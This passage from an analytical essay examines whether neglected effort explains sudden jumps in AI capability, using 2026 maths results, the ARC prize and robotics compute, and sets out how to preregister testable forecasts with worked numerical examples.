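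OpenAI's October release could show how much neglect by mathematicians matters, because the failures are on record too. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, counts solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. If neglect made problems easy, the success rate should be highest for problems with few earlier papers. Someone could check this by sorting the 4,000 problems by number of earlier papers, but they would also have to allow for difficulty, since people may have ignored some problems because they looked hopeless.

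### How AI developers' effort changed

Neglect by AI developers is a better candidate, though the evidence on their spending is patchy. In 2021 Christiano thought that investment in theorem proving could grow from around $1 million to $1 billion. The interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* recalls seeing an Olympiad gold listed as a goal in OpenAI's fundraising slides that year. In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets offered $10 million in prizes for AI that could win a gold. By 2025 OpenAI was spending months collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data.

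The effort spent on single problems then grew to a scale that no university department could match. OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents on Navier–Stokes, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) describes as costly. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year.

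Counting only those hours leaves out other people's earlier work. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on the problem with AI tools for almost a year and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Even a rumour can help a company decide where to spend. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into its software. By his account, OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data but did not answer the question about training.

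Effort rose enormously, and performance did too, but the timing fits the neglect explanation poorly, as it did with AlphaFold 2. By July 2025 at least three companies were competing at Olympiad mathematics, so the field had already had its chance to "pull an AlphaGo", yet the larger advance came afterwards. A defender can answer that effort kept multiplying, and the use of 10,000 agents makes that believable. Testing this answer would require the developers' budgets for mathematics in 2024, 2025 and 2026, which the companies don't publish, and a returns curve estimated from other data.

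The size of the jump is also hard to measure, because no score covers both Olympiad problems and the Riemann hypothesis. The time people need to solve a problem is a crude substitute. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad team, estimated that the contest's problems take the best humans about 100 minutes each. Suppose a famous problem takes a year of full-time research, or 120,000 minutes, which is surely too little. Getting from one to the other in sixteen months means about ten doublings. METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of tasks AI could do was doubling every seven months. At that rate, ten doublings take nearly six years, which puts the jump about four and a half years ahead of the trend. At the four-month rate METR found for the most recent models, the jump is about two years ahead.

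Even these figures may overstate AI performance, because METR counts tasks that a system completes half the time, while developers announce only the proofs that worked. For example, OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem in September and announced a solution to one.

Forecasters were still surprised. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Surprise alone doesn't establish that there was a jump, though, because steady progress can also surprise people when it reaches a famous problem and nobody has plotted the trend.

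Yudkowsky described the Riemann hypothesis as the one result that people had named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. It had been a favourite example. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing equipment to prove it. But Bostrom was illustrating how a harmless goal could have terrible consequences, and he attached no date or probability to a proof. Such an example is not a prediction, and it does not favour Yudkowsky's account of takeoff over Christiano's.

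The proofs are weak evidence against the prohibitive version too. A Millennium problem carries a $1 million prize, which is small compared with what AI companies spend, and nobody has shown that customers will pay much for theorems. Christiano's test compares what research costs with what the result is worth. By that test, an expensive proof of a famous theorem is not surprising, but a similar leap in software or drug design would be, because customers do pay for those.

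### A shortage with an expiry date

Some claims of underinvestment are much easier to check because they come with a date on which they should stop being true. The best example concerns reasoning models. These are language models that developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage of training, and that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains.

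In May 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated how long developers could keep making such gains with little computing. His *How far can reasoning models scale?* starts from OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times as much computing for reasoning training as its predecessor, o1. He argued that if developers kept increasing this tenfold every few months, reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training computing, about fourfold a year.

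Suppose reasoning training uses a hundredth as much compute as the largest runs and grows tenfold every four months. The largest runs grow about 1.6-fold in the same time, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 6.3 every four months and closes after ten months. A thousandfold gap would close after fifteen months, so a tenfold error in the estimated gap changes the closing date by about five months.

You was more cautious about performance, saying only that progress in reasoning models might slow once the gap had closed. By the summer of 2026 the year in his prediction had passed, and progress had not slowed, at least in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both came after that date. If easy growth in reasoning training had been the main source of progress, one would have expected progress to slow.

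This does not refute his claim about computing. Companies seldom reveal how they divide their training budgets, so outsiders can't tell when most of them reached the limit. xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4 had used about as much computing for reasoning as for the earlier stage of training, which would mean xAI reached the limit ten months before the predicted date. Other sources of progress may also have taken over, including better methods and the use of thousands of agents at once. Anyone who now says that running many agents was the neglected input, and that progress will slow when companies run out of chips for them, should also give a date for the slowdown.

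### A prize for a neglected puzzle

The most clearly dated rise in effort known is on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Google researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Most of the puzzles are easy for people, but the winner of a 2020 contest solved only about 20% of the hidden ones, and by early 2024 the best score was about 33%.

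In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop announced a prize fund of more than $1 million. They said that few AI researchers had heard of the benchmark and that they wanted more people to work on it. They therefore claimed publicly that the benchmark was neglected before more people began working on it.

The scores rose at once. Within a week Ryan Greenblatt had solved about 50% of an easier public set of puzzles by having GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each one. When the contest closed in November, the best score on the hidden puzzles was 55.5%. At the old rate of just over three points a year, reaching that score would have taken about six years. The permissive version predicts such a jump.

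The quantitative version does less well. The contest drew 1,430 teams, a little over five times the 265 in a similar contest in 2023, but the best score rose about 17 times as fast as before. Even if progress were proportional to the number of teams, a factor of three would remain unexplained. The unexplained factor is larger if the baseline is the 2020 contest, which had around 900 teams. Language models had also improved a great deal since 2020, and the prize may simply have led people to apply them to puzzles the models could already have solved.

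OpenAI's o3 makes it even harder to credit the prize for the progress. In December 2024 it scored 76% on a similar hidden set within the organisers' spending limit, and 88% with far more computing. OpenAI had trained it partly on ARC's public puzzles, so the prize's publicity may have helped. But o3 was a general reasoning model that would have existed without the prize.

In March 2025 the organisers released a second, harder version, ARC-AGI-2. This version was not neglected, since it had another large prize and the leading AI companies began to quote their scores on it. Reasoning models started below 5%. The best had reached 16% by July, 45% in November and 54% in December, and in February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini scored about 85%. Attention clearly did not make progress slow, but it is harder to judge whether it made progress smooth, because a new test has no past trend to compare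 scores with, and the organisers had not said beforehand how large a single step would count as a jump.

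## What a testable version must state beforehand

The ARC organisers could have settled what counts as a jump by publishing one number before anyone took the harder test. This is called preregistration, in which scientists record their predictions, and the rules for judging them, before they have the data. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), this lets reviewers tell predictions from explanations made afterwards. AI journals and conferences do not require it.

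*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because people can adjust prompts, models and evaluations until performance looks good. Some researchers think preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Reinterpreting a jump takes even less effort than rerunning such an experiment, since it only requires a new description of the field.

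### Six items and the escapes they close

A forecaster who wants to test the neglect explanation should first define the field by naming the task and listing the kinds of work that count as effort on it, including work on methods nobody has tried yet. Otherwise a defender of the explanation could decide after a jump that the winning technique was a small field of its own.

The forecaster must also define the performance measure by recording the exact version of the test, the hardware and time a system may use, the earlier system used as the baseline, and the past results that make up the trend. Otherwise a defender can switch to a score that makes the gain look ordinary, or a critic to one that makes it look enormous. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI ability has this problem, because none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement,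 as degrees Celsius do for temperature. If he is right, a forecaster can still measure the size of a leap on one named test, though not in general.

A forecaster can choose the trend fairly objectively by fitting several curves to past results and comparing how well each predicts results it was not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. A forecaster who had assumed a straight line on those three would probably have mistaken some of this acceleration for jumps.

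The forecaster must also state how effort will be measured and give specific values for before and after the expected increase, such as "$200,000 a year" rather than "very little funding." This prevents a defender of the explanation from searching afterward for an input that was scarce, as one could by citing engineers in protein folding. If the forecaster lists several inputs, they must say which one will decide the test.

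The returns curve needs a value for λ, the discount for duplicated work, and a range that reflects how unsure the forecaster is. Both should come from other fields or from earlier years, so that no one can choose the curve to fit the jump. A very wide range would still allow that. If effort rises a hundredfold and λ could be anything from 0.1 to 1, progress could speed up by a factor of anywhere from 1.6 to 100.

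The last two items are the gains that would refute the claim, whether too small or too large, and an expiry date. Specifying the gains prevents a defender from calling any result roughly what they expected, and the expiry date prevents them from saying that the jump is still coming.

### A worked entry

Suppose a forecaster makes this entry for an invented field, software that schedules operating theatres. The test has no maximum score.

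| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Field boundary | All work on scheduling operating theatres, by any method |
| Performance measure | Best score on version 3 of the test, on a standard computer; past trend of 10 points a year |
| Input measure | Yearly spending, expected to rise from $200,000 to $20 million |
| Returns curve | λ = 0.5, with a 90% chance of being between 0.4 and 0.6; no rise in difficulty |
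| Refuting gain | Less than 125 points or more than 320 |
| Expiry date | Two years after the new money arrives |

Spending rises a hundredfold, so the pace of progress should rise tenfold:

100^0.5 = 10

10 points a year × 10 × 2 years = 200 points

At the ends of the range for λ, progress is 6.3 or 15.8 times as fast as before, which gives a gain of 126 or 317 points. The forecaster rounds these figures to get the thresholds. If the field becomes harder as scores rise, the gain will be smaller, and a more careful entry would also estimate how much smaller.

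A gain of 200 points in two years would equal 20 years of progress. If it arrived all at once, it would be a jump of 18 years. The entry counts the whole gain over the two years, so it doesn't matter whether the developers publish every month or only at the end.

Now suppose the best score rises by 210 points. The entry has passed, but how strongly this supports the neglect explanation depends on how probable the result was under rival explanations. The forecaster put 90% on a gain between 125 and 320 points. Someone who thinks jumps come from rare discoveries might have put only 20% on that range, in which case the result favours the neglect explanation by 4.5 to one.

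If the score rises by 600 points, the entry has failed, because progress was 30 times as fast as before and the added money should have made it at most 16 times as fast. Many people will still say that this is just what happens when money reaches a neglected field. The forecaster can conclude that λ is really about 0.74, but has to use that value in a new entry for another field and leave this one on record as a failure.

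A rise of only 45 points also refutes the entry. The money came and progress little more than doubled, so a lack of money was probably not what had held the field back. New teams may need longer than two years to become productive, but the forecaster should have allowed for that when choosing the expiry date.

Spending might also fall short of what the forecaster expected. If it rises only 25-fold, the same formula predicts 100 points, with a range of about 72 to 138. If it doesn't rise at all, the prediction can't be tested. Some researchers who preregister experiments already plan for this. Before collecting data for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers listed "premise not met" as a possible result. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) records every prediction in a ledger as passed, failed or unscoreable, and an unscoreable prediction can never become a pass or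 a failure.

A forecaster whose 90% ranges are accurate will still miss about one time in ten, so one failed entry is not enough reason to abandon the returns curve. But if ten independent entries each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that four or more fail is only about 1.3%. The forecaster could therefore promise to abandon the curve if four or more of the first ten entries fail.

### Predictions that separate neglect from its rivals

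Several predictions can distinguish the neglect explanation from the idea that jumps come from big discoveries or from thresholds:

| What to observe | If neglect causes jumps | If something else does |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that somebody marked as neglected beforehand | Most jumps happen here | Thresholds produce jumps regardless of past effort |
| Crowded fields | Jumps are rare | Big discoveries still produce jumps |
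| Size of the gain | Rises with the added effort | Depends on the idea, so a tiny increase in effort may bring a huge gain |
| Progress once investment has caught up | Slows, or at least stops speeding up | Depends on when the new method runs out of improvements |
| Older methods given the new budget | Gain much of the same ground | Gain little |

Knowing which fields have jumps does not establish the cause, since progress may be more uneven in small fields. The size of the gain is better evidence because it is measured within the same field, before and after effort rises.

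The neglect explanation predicts a slowdown only if the problem gets harder or funding falls. In the worked entry, difficulty stays constant, so the field will keep gaining 100 points a year for as long as it keeps its larger budget. In that case, the explanation predicts that the pace will stay steady and that another jump will require another large multiplication of effort.

Trying older methods today is the most direct test, but it is hard to do fairly. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of research notes, quotes a proposal to combine modern hardware with the understanding of neural networks that people had in the 1970s or 1980s, and see how much a researcher or student could replicate. But a modern student can't forget what later researchers learned, and may choose better settings than anyone would have chosen in 1985.

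### Why anecdotes cannot settle it

A list of famous jumps leaves out the fields that did not jump. Suppose there are 1,000 neglected fields and 50 crowded ones, and both kinds are equally likely to jump. Five jumps chosen at random would have a 78% chance of all coming from neglected fields (0.952⁵). The list would look like excellent evidence for the neglect explanation even though neglect had no effect.

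A blind survey of fields avoids this problem. Suppose that over ten years, 5% of crowded fields jump and 20% of neglected ones do. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of fields they need in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.05)²

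n = 7.84 × 0.2075 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 72

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two counts vary by chance. A slightly more careful formula gives 76, so the survey needs about 75 fields in each group, or 150 altogether. It should find about four jumps in the crowded fields and 15 in the neglected ones.

If neglected fields were four times as likely to jump as crowded ones, a test with only ten fields in each group would still fail to show more jumps among the neglected fields about a quarter of the time. Even the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied would be too few.

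Even 150 fields may be too few, because the formula assumes that fields jump independently, and one new language model can raise scores in many fields at once. If fields come in clusters of five, and the correlation within a cluster is 0.2, the survey needs 1.8 times as many fields, or 135 in each group.

The prohibitive version needs its own threshold for how rare jumps must be in crowded fields. Four jumps among 75 crowded fields would be consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. Christiano might call 2% rare, but he would have to say beforehand whether 13% is rare too.

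### What Brundage and AI Impacts proposed

Brundage proposed parts of this test in 2015. He complained that people seldom described their theories of AI progress in enough detail for anyone to evaluate them. He wanted models of progress to treat hardware as a separate variable, partly because faster computers make existing programs stronger or quicker and also let researchers try more ideas. He suggested measuring human effort through publications and funding in each part of AI, then comparing it with past rates of progress to find out what caused what.

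Brundage also reviewed forecasting research, which had found that short-term technology forecasts did better than long-term ones and numerical forecasts did better than verbal ones. Both findings favour entries like the two-year one above. But he was proposing a research programme, and did not estimate a returns curve or name a result that would refute one.

AI Impacts said it would expect more jumps around the arrival of human-level AI if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on a measure that had been "a focus of some prior effort". Such a jump would raise the observed rate of jumps and suggest that the many people who expect sudden progress in AI had good reasons, even if they had not explained them well. AI Impacts was discussing the claim, which it had not investigated, that AlphaZero had been a jump in the ability to play several games with one system.

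This condition excludes jumps that happen only because nobody had been trying. AI Impacts gives the example of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, whose number could soar if one rich person took an interest. But the condition does not specify how much prior effort is enough, how far the group's expectations would rise, or which trend the jump is measured against. AlphaFold 2 followed plenty of prior effort, but its jump was about four years or about 18 depending on the trend, so AI Impacts could count it as meeting the condition or not.

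### Scoring neglect today

Robotics is a good candidate for a real entry. Epoch AI estimated that, as of August 2025, the leading robotic manipulation models, which control robots in tasks such as folding laundry, were trained with about 1% as much computing as the largest AI models in other areas. The estimate leaves out many systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because their developers had not published enough information.

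Even this simple score depends on which computing counts as part of robotics. The 1% includes the computing used to train any language or image model built into the robot's software. Among ten models that Epoch examined, the largest training effort specific to robotics used about 10²³ operations, roughly 1/2,000 of what the leading models elsewhere were using. Robotics therefore looks about twenty times as neglected if borrowed models don't count.

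Robotics looks less neglected when measured by investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI robotics companies at $7.84 billion in 2025. The category that includes AI infrastructure, models and research received $143.2 billion, about 18 times as much. These totals exclude what companies like Google spend on their own projects, as well as Chinese government funds, which had put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies by 2023. Almost $8 billion a year pays for many large laboratories, so robotics is neglected compared with language models but not by the standard Christiano used for Go.

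Epoch doubts that developers are simply unwilling to use more computing for robots, since many of the best manipulation models come from companies that train much larger models for other purposes. It suspects that scarce robot data and hardware limits make additional computing less useful. If so, low spending on computing is partly a result of slow progress, and extra money would bring little until those limits eased, after which Epoch says progress could be rapid. A forecaster could make separate entries for a rise in computing alone and a rise in both computing and data.

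Similar scores are possible in other fields. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) sorts AI systems by what they do, and Epoch AI keeps a separate list of biology models. But training figures leave out most of the effort. When Epoch AI examined three developers, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs used a minority of each one's research computing. Nobody seems to have a complete breakdown of the world's AI computing by field. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing probably have less than half of the total, and it does not divide up the rest.

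Robotics may also produce an awkward dispute over what counts as robotics effort. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that robots have gained little from recent general models, because robotics laboratories mostly train their own models on their own data. But it thinks a sufficiently capable general model might suddenly speed up progress, by controlling robots itself or by greatly improving how people train them. A defender of the neglect explanation could then say that robotics had been neglected, while a critic could say that the best-funded part of AI had produced the jump. An entry written now should settle this by stating that if spending on general models counts as robotics effort after the jump, it also counts before the jump, in which case effort will hardly have multiplied.

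### Secret projects, changing tests and forecasts that attract money

Companies often hide how much effort they put into a project. Some of this information comes out later, as when MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research computing while preparing to go public. A forecaster can allow a year after the expiry date for such figures to appear, then mark the entry unscoreable if they don't. Leaving out unscoreable entries could bias the record, because the most surprising jumps may come from the most secretive projects. Anyone who reports the passes and failures should therefore list the unscoreable jumps too.

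Tests change too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announces that on 4 November 2026 the group moved its Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, to a new statistical method. The new method may well be better, but the change can alter the size of both past and future gains. Forecasters should keep a copy of the old method and use it to judge the entry. They should also choose a test that leaves room for the predicted gain, since a program that already scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points.

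A forecast that a neglected field is about to make large gains can also change the result, because investors may crowd into the field. AI Impacts gives a reason to expect this, using a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money.

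One solution is to seal the forecast. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), researchers stored a predicted value of 0.435, give or take 0.03, with the time and a hash of the file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the hash. A forecaster could publish only the hash, then reveal the forecast when it expires. The researchers kept their own records, but a forecaster with something to gain should leave the hash with someone independent. The forecaster should also announce how many forecasts are sealed, because otherwise they could seal ten that contradict one another and reveal only the one that proved correct.

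Attracting money does less harm to an entry that predicts how much progress each increase in effort will bring, because the investors then supply the increase. But investors choose fields that already look promising. A funder could avoid this bias by listing 40 neglected fields, drawing 20 at random and multiplying their budgets by the same amount. Twenty fields in each group would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, a little less than the typical spread between fields, because the funder would compare average gains rather than count rare jumps. This lottery would test whether added effort speeds up neglected fields, but not the prohibitive version, because no funder can multiply the world's spending on chips or language models by a hundred.
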